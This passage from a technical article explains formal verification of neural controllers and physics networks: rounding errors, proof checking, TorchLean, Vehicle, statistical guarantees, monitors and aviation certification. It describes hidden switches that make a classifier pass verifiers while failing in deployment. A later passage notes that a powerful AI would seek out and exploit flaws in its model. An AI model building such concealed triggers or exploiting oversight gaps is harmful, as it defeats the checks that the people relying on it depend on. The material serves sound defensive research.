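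These attacks used inputs or networks chosen to leave almost no margin. Rounding errors of this size would not affect a claim about a physical quantity that holds by a wide margin. But Jia and Rinard warn against just claiming slightly less than was verified, such as a tolerance of 0.09999 after verifying 0.1. A network can magnify rounding errors, and the final layer of their special network could multiply the scores by ten million. A safe margin therefore requires an actual bound on the rounding error.

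### Sound for real numbers but not for the program

Many verifiers now round their own calculations outwards, so that the interval they return contains the network's exact output. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that the running program's output can still lie outside that interval. One of its constructions, cut down to four terms, is

1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216

A verifier and a program can get different results for 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 if they add the terms in different orders. Above 16,777,216, 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent only even integers. A verifier that adds from left to right gets 2, then 16,777,218, then 2. Every step is exact, so it returns the interval [2, 2]. A program that starts with 16,777,216 and adds the ones separately loses each of them to rounding, so it prints 0 after the subtraction. The verifier's interval contains the exact sum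 but not the program's output.

The paper uses sums like this as hidden switches in a digit classifier. The classifier normally gets 98.11% of test images right. When a switch detects a particular precision or order of addition, the network's answers change and accuracy falls to 0.11%. With one of these switches, a PyTorch program on a GPU got 0.11% right when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

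None of the eight verifiers tested was sound for every version of the classifier. All of them missed a switch triggered by a precision different from their own and another triggered by a rare order of addition. That order did not occur in any of the eight computing environments the paper tested, so the second failure matters only if a proof has to cover every possible order. Four verifiers detected a switch with a more common trigger, but the paper attributes this to luck.

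A network trained on physical data is unlikely to contain such a switch by accident. The attack matters more when someone receives a network from a supplier they do not trust and relies on a verifier to decide whether it is safe.

One way to make a proof cover the actual program is to fix the precision, the rounding rule and the order of every addition, then have the verifier follow them exactly. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval arithmetic is sound for the program in this case. A proof made this way may no longer apply after a library update or a move to a different processor.

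Another option is a looser bound that holds for every order. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the rounding error of a 32-bit sum of n terms to about

n × 0.00000006 × (sum of the terms' absolute values)

provided that no number becomes too large or too small for the format. In the example above this allows an error of about 8, so the widened interval contains both 2 and 0. For a unit with 40 inputs, where every input and weight lies between −1 and 1, the limit is about 0.0001. In the worst case, each further layer of this kind can enlarge the error 40-fold, so the limit becomes loose in a deep network. With 64-bit numbers all these errors start out about 500 million times smaller. For a small PINN or controller, switching to 64-bit arithmetic may be the easiest fix.

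Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the network's numbers instead. If all weights and all unit outputs are multiples of 1/16, every exact weighted sum is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the program's error stays below 1/512, rounding the sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value, whatever the order of addition. But this requires training the network under the restriction and adding a rounding step for smooth activations such as tanh.

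### Checking a solver's proof

Even if the verifier has the right network and the right arithmetic, it may contain a bug, as the wrong answers in VNN-COMP show. Fast verifiers are large programs that are hard to prove correct. Checking a particular answer is often much easier.

To prove that the output of the earlier network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1, a solver may try thousands of lines before finding (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2 as upper bounds for the two units. A checker only needs to confirm that the two lines add up to 1 and that each is at least as high as its ReLU at both ends of the range. Checking the ends is enough to establish each bound because ReLU is convex.

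Branch-and-bound proofs can be checked the same way. The solver supplies the final list of boxes and a bound for each. The checker confirms that the boxes cover the whole region and that every bound is valid, without repeating the solver's unsuccessful attempts. If a bug makes the solver skip a box or report a bound that is too tight, the checker rejects the proof. Users therefore don't have to trust the solver, so it can use GPUs, heuristics and approximate arithmetic.

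Checking can be fast. George and colleagues checked bounds for a digit classifier with 64 inputs and no hidden layers in an average of 0.03 milliseconds per image.

The checker must test the right conditions. Zheng (2026), in *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, found 11 errors that invalidate the published certificate for one step of a fluid blow-up analysis, even though its calculations used exact arithmetic. The audit did not refute the theorem.

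### TorchLean

George and colleagues built TorchLean to keep training, execution and verification in one system. It runs inside the proof assistant Lean, which accepts a theorem only after a small core program has checked every step of its proof.

TorchLean represents a network as a graph, which is essentially a numbered list of operations. For ReLU(wx + b), the list is: read x, multiply by w, add b, apply ReLU. Every part of the system uses the same mathematical definition of each operation. With real numbers, the graph is the function that theorems describe. With 32-bit numbers, it is a program that runs, and with intervals, it gives bounds. TorchLean computes derivatives by going through the same list backwards. A network written in TorchLean therefore doesn't need an export step before verification. Array types also include the arrays' sizes, so Lean rejects many shape errors before the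 program runs.

The shared graph also simplifies proofs. For each supported operation, Lean proves that if the input intervals contain the true inputs, the output interval contains the true output. A general theorem then extends this to every graph made of those operations.

Lean does not prove everything in the system:

| Part of the system | Standing |
| --- | --- |
| Derivatives in exact arithmetic | Proved, if the derivative rule for each operation is correct |
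| Translation of a program into a graph | Proved for a simple class of programs |
| Interval and CROWN bounds | Proved for some operations |
| Bounds from outside solvers | Checked by a program written in Lean |
| Model of 32-bit arithmetic | Defined bit by bit, with proofs about basic operations |
| Match between that model and real processors | Assumed |
| GPU code | Assumed, with some tests |

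The processor assumption matters because the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic fixes the results of addition and multiplication, but not those of functions such as tanh. Two machines that follow the standard can therefore give slightly different values for the same PINN. Compilers may also reorder or combine operations to save time, which can change the values too.

### What TorchLean has verified

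In one test, TorchLean tried to prove 30 claims about a handwritten-digit classifier:

| Method | Claims proved | Time | Checked in Lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | 0 | 6 s | Yes |
| CROWN | 6 | 23 s | Yes |
| CROWN with slopes from an outside solver | 6 | 14 s | Yes |
| α-CROWN outside Lean | 13 | 8 s | No |

The 13 results in the last row come from an outside solver. They become theorems only if Lean checks the bounds behind them, so the verified total is six. Even those six depend on an assumption, because the checker used the processor's ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, whose behavior cannot be proved in Lean. A separate Python program also translated the networks from ONNX, so this test did include an export step.

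A second test measured how much explicit arithmetic slows computation. It used a controller training method like that of Li and colleagues, which searches for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions. With 10 candidate states and one search step, Python took about 0.015 seconds. TorchLean took about 1,212 seconds with its bit-by-bit model of 32-bit numbers, roughly 80,000 times as long.

In Python, 9 of the 10 candidates ended with a positive loss, which indicates a violation, compared with 7 in TorchLean. Rounding could explain this, but so could different starting points or another difference between the programs. TorchLean also computed an upper bound of 0.187 on the loss over a small box of states. Because this bound is above zero, it does not show that the conditions hold there.

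Training a controller under the explicit model makes little sense with a slowdown this large. It is more practical to train and search in ordinary software, then use Lean to check the finished network's certificate.

For PINNs, George and colleagues describe a more general method than the one they demonstrate. In the main text they use the term "full verification" but say that the residual is within tolerance "at verification points", which would leave the gaps between those points unchecked. A theorem in the appendix does certify the residual throughout a box, provided that intervals for u, u_t, u_x and u_xx hold everywhere in the box and together keep the residual within the tolerance.

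The appendix also outlines a checker for Burgers' equation that uses interval arithmetic to combine the four intervals. Plain interval arithmetic gave much looser bounds than ∂-CROWN on the Burgers network of Eiras and colleagues, so a useful region certificate in Lean would probably need tighter bounds from an outside solver.

### Joining a network proof to a proof about the machine

A machine's software contains more than a network, and a safety proof must also cover the rest of the software and the machine's motion. Daggitt and colleagues split the task into two claims, where P is some property of a controller:

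- The network has property P.
- Every controller with property P keeps the machine safe.

Together, the two claims imply that the machine is safe with this network. A neural network solver proves the first, and a person proves the second in a theorem prover, which can handle induction over time and differential equations but would struggle with thousands of learned weights. The second proof does not depend on the weights, so if someone retrains the network, only the first claim needs a new proof.

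Both proofs must use exactly the same P. In the crosswind example from the previous section, P limits the network's output in terms of the last two sensor readings, and the network takes the newer reading as its first input. If the solver's version of P put the older reading first, both proofs could be correct and the car could still leave the road. Teuber and colleagues divided their aircraft proof in a similar way but combined the two parts by hand, so no program checked that they matched.

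Daggitt and colleagues address this with a specification language called Vehicle. The user writes P once, and Vehicle translates it into a training objective, questions for a solver such as Marabou, and definitions for a theorem prover. It now supports the theorem provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Daggitt and colleagues proved in each of them that the car stays on the road forever.

The car moves in discrete time steps, which keeps the proof short. Their main case study is a medical device with a neural controller, which they model in continuous time with differential equations. They proved in Rocq that the device remains safe for all time. As far as they know, this is the first such proof for a continuous system with a neural controller in a general-purpose theorem prover.

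The technique reportedly also applies to other systems with exponential decay, where some measure v of the distance from the desired state satisfies v′ ≤ −kv for a positive constant k. It follows that v(t) ≤ v(0)e^(−kt), so v never exceeds its starting value. The solver has to prove that the network's output always stays within limits that make the first inequality true.

The combined proof still depends on the solver. If Marabou wrongly reports that the network has property P, the theorem prover's conclusion about the car no longer follows. A checkable certificate from the solver would remove this dependence.

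A proof must also allow for rounding error. The crosswind proof leaves no margin for it, because it uses the full 1.25 by which the network's output may differ from its formula. If rounding pushes the difference past 1.25 when the controller runs, the next sensor reading could exceed 3.25, and the solver has proved nothing about the network for readings above that value.

The solver can leave room for rounding by proving a limit of 1.249. The proof then holds as long as the error in the controller's output is below 0.001. This margin doesn't have to grow with time, because the old position and velocity cancel at every step and past rounding errors cancel with them.

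## From the equations to the physical system

The crosswind proof assumes that the wind changes by at most 1 per step and that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. Verifiers and theorem provers use these limits but cannot check whether they hold for the real car. If heavy rain makes the sensor read 0.4 too high, the car may leave the road even though the theorem is still true.

Certificates for simulations and other controllers depend on similar assumptions about the equations, the values of their constants and the accuracy of the sensors. These assumptions concern the last step in the argument, the gap |u − c| between the true solution u of the equations and the physical quantity c.

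### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks that the equations describe the real system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the definitions used in structural engineering in its Concept Paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024). Verification compares a computational model with a reference model, while validation compares a model with empirical data, taking into account the model's intended use.

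To validate the diffusion-sorption equation, for example, an engineer could run contaminated water through a column of soil and compare the measured concentrations with the predicted ones. Good agreement supports the equation for that soil and that range of concentrations, but it doesn't prove that the equation holds in the rest of the field, where the porosity may differ. Errors can also cancel, as when a wrong porosity and a wrong sorption constant together fit one experiment but not the next.

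Surrogates need particular care because their training and test data may all come from a simulator, in which case the tests measure only the gap between the surrogate and the simulator. EASA therefore asks applicants to record how accurate the simulator is, and to identify and reduce the extra uncertainty from the surrogate, which it calls "another step away from reality". If a simulator's stress predictions can be off by 5 MPa and a surrogate is proven to match them within 1 MPa, the total error can reach 6 MPa. Proving a match within 0.1 MPa would lower that only to 5.1 MPa.

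The medical device that Daggitt and colleagues verified shows how specific a proof's assumptions can be. Its neural controller chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, and the proof shows that the concentration in the patient's blood never exceeds a safe limit. The model treats the body as a single well-mixed volume V, which absorbs the drug at a rate k_a and eliminates it at a rate k_e. A single dose D then produces a peak concentration of

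(D/V) × (k_a/k_e)^(−k_e/(k_a − k_e))

The network solver checks that the current concentration plus the peak from the next dose stays within the limit. The proof also requires each dose to peak before the next is given, so that the concentration from earlier doses can only decline.

The theorem in Rocq holds for any two different positive rates, but the solver checks the network for particular values. The published example uses k_a = 3.5 and k_e = 4.5, which give a peak of 0.32 × D/V. The kidneys remove most vancomycin. If a patient's kidneys worked half as fast as assumed, the peak would be 0.45 × D/V, about 40% higher, and a dose that passed the check could exceed the limit. The network's five inputs are drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, none of which directly measures kidney function. The device is a demonstration trained on simulated data, but a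 real one would need the same check for every elimination rate a patient might have.

### One proof for many possible machines

A proof can allow for errors in the equations by covering a whole set of machines, as long as the real one belongs to that set. We can add an unknown disturbance w to the one-variable machine from the section on stability certificates. With the controller u = −x, its motion becomes

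x′ = x³ − x + w, where w lies between −d and d

The disturbance could be wind, friction or anything else that the equation leaves out. With V = x²,

V′ = −2x²(1 − x²) + 2xw

For x between 0.1 and 0.9, the first term is at most −0.0038 by the earlier single interval bound, and the second term is at most 1.8d. This proves that V falls if d is below 0.0038/1.8, or about 0.0021.

The exact condition is that V falls at a positive state x whenever d is less than x(1 − x²). Over this range, x(1 − x²) is smallest at x = 0.1, where it equals 0.099. The controller therefore tolerates a disturbance about 47 times larger than the single interval bound can prove. The loose bound did not matter without a disturbance, but with one it reduces how much modelling error the proof can cover.

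| Calculation | Largest disturbance it allows |
| --- | --- |
| One interval bound on V′ | 0.0021 |
| One interval bound after dividing V′ by 2x | 0.019 |
| Eight intervals of width 0.1, after dividing | 0.096 |
| Exact condition | 0.099 |

Dividing by 2x helps because the first bound combines the weakest restoring force, near x = 0.1, with the strongest effect of the disturbance on V, near x = 0.9. Splitting the range of x removes most of the remaining looseness in the bound.

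The proof shows that any state that starts within 0.9 of the target gets to within 0.1 of it and stays there, even if the disturbance keeps changing. The state may never reach the target. A constant disturbance of 0.05, for example, makes it settle near 0.05. If the state only needs to get within 0.2 of the target, the machine can tolerate a disturbance of up to 0.171. But a constant disturbance above 0.385 drives the state out of the region of attraction from any starting point.

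If the engineer knows which constant is uncertain, the proof can usually cover more of its possible values. Suppose the real machine follows x′ = ax³ + u, where a may differ from 1. Then V′ = −2x²(1 − ax²), which is negative for all nonzero states up to 0.9 as long as a is below 1.23. Treating the difference (a − 1)x³ as an arbitrary disturbance of at most 0.099 would cover values of a only up to about 1.13. It would also no longer prove convergence to the target, because it allows a disturbance there, where the real difference is zero. However, keeping a in the calculation gives the verifier one more input to split. With many uncertain constants, it is often more practical to keep the most important ones and treat the rest as a disturbance.

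A more accurate network can also make up for a less accurate sensor. In the crosswind example, with a sensor error of up to 0.3, the next reading could reach 3.45, but the solver checked the network only for readings up to 3.25. If the network's adjustment stays within 1.05 of its formula, instead of 1.25, the next reading stays within the range the solver checked and the proof works.

### Finding a limit for the disturbance

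Some limits come from physics or a component's specification. For example, a motor has a maximum force, and a manufacturer may guarantee a sensor's accuracy over a range of temperatures. For most other effects, engineers have to measure how far the machine's motion differs from what the equations predict.

Suppose the largest difference in 1,000 measurements of the one-variable machine is 0.08, which is below the permitted 0.099. Setting d to 0.08 would not prove the machine safe, because the largest sampled disturbance, like the largest sampled residual, is not a bound on the values that weren't sampled.

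The data do support a weaker claim. If the next measurement is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,001, it has a 1/1,001 chance of being the largest, so the chance that it exceeds 0.08 is at most about 0.1%. At ten measurements a second, that still allows an average of 36 measurements above 0.08 an hour.

Engineers usually want a guarantee for a whole flight, so they should record the largest difference in each flight and treat it as one measurement. After 99 flights, the chance that the next flight's largest difference exceeds all the earlier ones is at most 1%. This bound is much more useful, but it requires 99 flights and still assumes that the next flight resembles them.

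### Statistical guarantees

The argument above is the simplest case of conformal prediction. In general, one uses the kth smallest of n measured errors as a limit, and the next error stays within that limit with a probability of at least k/(n + 1). With 99 measurements, for example, the 95th smallest gives a 95% guarantee. The method doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for models far too large for a verifier. It assumes only that the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

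For the diffusion-sorption network, the largest squared residual at 10,000 random points was 0.0011, so the chance that another random point exceeds this value is at most 1 in 10,001. This guarantee limits how often larger residuals occur but not how large they are, so the value of 21.09 in the larger sample doesn't contradict it. A region guarantee covers every point, and the certified limit for this network is 21.34.

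Conformal guarantees also hold only on average over all cases. If one day in ten is stormy, limits that hold on every calm day and on half of all stormy days are right 95% of the time. That may be acceptable for a weather forecast, but not for a drone that has to land in a storm.

To support safety claims, engineers often count failures instead. If n independent trials produce no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The simulations of the 12-variable quadrotor put this limit at about three in a million. Aviation usually requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, and showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure.

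EASA also asks for generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network may perform in operation than in development. One formula in its Concept Paper bounds this gap by

√((D × log(2N/D) + log(1/δ))/N)

where N is the number of training samples, D is the VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns the type of model can fit, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. With D = 13,000, roughly the number of parameters in an ACAS Xu network, 100,000 samples give a limit of 0.6 on an error rate that can't exceed 1. Reducing the limit to 0.01 would take about 1.6 billion samples. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and points to bounds that depend on separate test data instead. A standard bound of that kind needs only about 18,000 independent test cases to estimate an error rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

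All of these statistical methods assume that future cases resemble the data. The power-grid tests of Venzke and colleagues show how this assumption can fail. On the 118-bus grid, the largest sampled violation was 149 megawatts, and the probability that another sample drawn the same way would exceed it was at most 1 in 100,001. But real loads often rise together, for example on a cold evening, and the samples contained hardly any such cases. The solver found a worst-case violation of 998 megawatts.

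Feedback also causes a problem because a controller's actions influence which states it encounters. Suppose that the one-variable machine really follows x′ = 1.5x³ + u, while the engineers' equation has x³ in place of 1.5x³. They collect data with a cautious controller that keeps x within 0.3 of the target, where the equation's error is never more than 0.0135, far below the permitted 0.099. They then use the controller u = −x for a task that starts at x = 0.9, where the error is 0.36, and x grows without bound. More data from the cautious controller would not have revealed the larger error. The climate simulations of Sarauer and colleagues are a real example of such feedback.

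In 2021, Gibbs and Candès introduced an adaptive method that does not assume exchangeability. It raises the error limit after each error that exceeds the limit and lowers it slowly otherwise, which keeps the long-run share of such errors close to a chosen target. But the method adjusts only after an error has exceeded the limit, so it is of little use when a single such error can cause a crash.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

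Engineers can also check the machine while it runs. In a common design, a monitor runs alongside an unverified neural controller and switches to a simpler, verified controller when the state gets close to a dangerous region.

For the one-variable machine, the fallback can be u = −x, which keeps x between −0.9 and 0.9 if the disturbance is below 0.099. Suppose that the motor's action can't exceed 1 and that the monitor reads the state every 0.1 time units. Within the safe range, the state can move outwards at a speed of at most

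0.9³ + 1 + 0.099 = 1.83

so it moves less than 0.19 between readings. If the monitor switches whenever a reading is more than 0.7 from the target, the fallback takes over before the state reaches 0.9. The neural controller can then choose any action that the motor allows, and the proof still holds.

This moves the assumptions to other parts of the system. The disturbance limit must be correct, the switch must work immediately, and the fallback must act fast enough. If the sensor can be off by 0.05, the monitor has to switch at 0.65. A lower threshold also interrupts the neural controller more often, which may remove much of the reason for using it.

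The climate model of Sarauer and colleagues used a simple version of this idea, with rules that corrected impossible or extreme outputs. These rules act on individual values, which is much easier than guaranteeing that the simulated climate is realistic.

A monitor can also test a proof's assumptions. In the crosswind example, the car knows its last three sensor readings and its controller's latest adjustment, so it can compute

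newest reading − 2 × middle reading + oldest reading − adjustment

According to the equations of motion, this equals the latest change in the wind plus a combination of the three sensor errors. It lies between −2 and 2 if the assumptions hold. A value of 3 would show that an assumption about the wind, the sensor or the equations was false, and the car could then slow down or stop.

The assumptions can fail even when the monitored value stays within its limits. If the sensor's error grows by 0.1 at every step, the three errors cancel exactly and the monitor raises no alarm. The controller keeps the readings near the centre while the car drifts off the road. Detecting this requires a second source of information, such as another type of sensor.

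EASA's Concept Paper calls for systems that can monitor three things:

- whether the inputs stay within the specified operating conditions
- whether the outputs stay within the specified performance limits
- whether the system's confidence in its outputs is high enough

A region guarantee makes the first check more precise, because the monitor can compare each input with the exact region the proof covers. EASA also wants the monitor to check the distribution of the inputs, since every value can be within its range while the overall pattern differs from that of the training data.

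### How far can such proofs reach?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of argument to powerful AI systems. The approach combines a world model, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification in that model. The controller proofs described earlier have the same structure, with equations of motion as the world model. The proposal also allows proofs that only put an upper bound on the probability of harm. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to develop tools for this approach.

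Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that the physical world is too messy for strong guarantees. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and even with such rules, software could hardly get accurate enough models and data about initial conditions. One of Dickson's examples is deciding whether a DNA sequence could harm people. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds likens the requirements for a proof about biology to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly favours formally verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

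Omohundro replies that engineers already work with a stack of models, each justified by the one below. A chip designer reasons about digital circuits, which rest on a physical layout, which rests on the physics of the materials. In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), he writes that he has met a lot of misunderstanding and scepticism about such proofs. Supporters can also point out that physicists know the basic laws of everyday matter very well.

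Those laws do not help much with the constants that a proof needs, such as the porosity of a particular patch of soil. But a proof doesn't need a complete set of rules. The crosswind theorem uses no theory of weather, only a limit on how fast the wind can change. Dickson's point about models and data is harder to answer, because someone has to establish such limits, and they have to be small enough for the proof to succeed. Engineers can often find a usable limit for a drone, but nobody currently knows how to write down the equations for the effect of an unknown DNA sequence on the human body, or how to limit their error.

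How far a model can be trusted also depends on whether something is searching for its flaws. Omohundro says weak models often suffice against a typical human adversary, but a powerful AI system would look for weaknesses in the model and exploit them. Design optimisers already exploit flaws in surrogate models by accident. The wind does not search for flaws, so a disturbance limit from flight data is more trustworthy for a drone than a similar limit would be for a system that can choose its own circumstances.

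By 2026, AI had made proofs easier to find, but systems such as Cao and colleagues' LLM2Cert start from given equations. Finding proofs faster does not improve measurements of wind, soil or patients. Of the neural controllers described earlier that have closed-loop proofs, the largest run simulated machines with 12 state variables. These results support Omohundro's view for small engineered systems, but they are not evidence that the approach will work for an AI system acting freely in the world.

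### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance on evidence for machine learning. EASA's Concept Paper requires applicants to verify that a trained model is stable throughout its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to operate. The anticipated evidence is a set of test cases that includes normal conditions, edge cases and corner cases, so the paper does not require a region guarantee.

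EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness in adverse conditions but says that current ones "appear to be limited to local evaluations", which usually means checking small changes around individual inputs. This is a fair description for large image networks but too pessimistic for small networks, since verifiers have proved or disproved properties of ACAS Xu and other control networks over large input regions. EASA also suggests using mixed-integer programs to search for inputs that make a network fail, then adding those inputs to the training data.

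EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace have tested formal methods on an industrial network that estimates how much longer mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, these methods helped check the network's stability, its robustness and whether it behaved as intended. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground, so there is more time for other checks to catch an error than there would be with a flight controller.

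The rules are still developing. In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and opening them for comment. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply these specifications to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. Comments closed on 12 August.

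In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. This evidence includes robustness testing and performance monitoring, but the paper does not mention formal proof. EASA also says that an AI-based tool may not need qualification (formal approval) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This could favour some of the methods described earlier, such as a surrogate that only proposes designs for a trusted simulator to check.

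Two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a standard called ARP6983 / ED-324. According to a presentation of the seventh draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change after deployment. Aviation grades functions from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety, and the draft goes no higher than level C. Many neural flight controllers would therefore fall outside it, however strong their proofs. The presentation does not mention formal methods, though the standard may cover them.

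The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and a supporting report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project that ended in 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.
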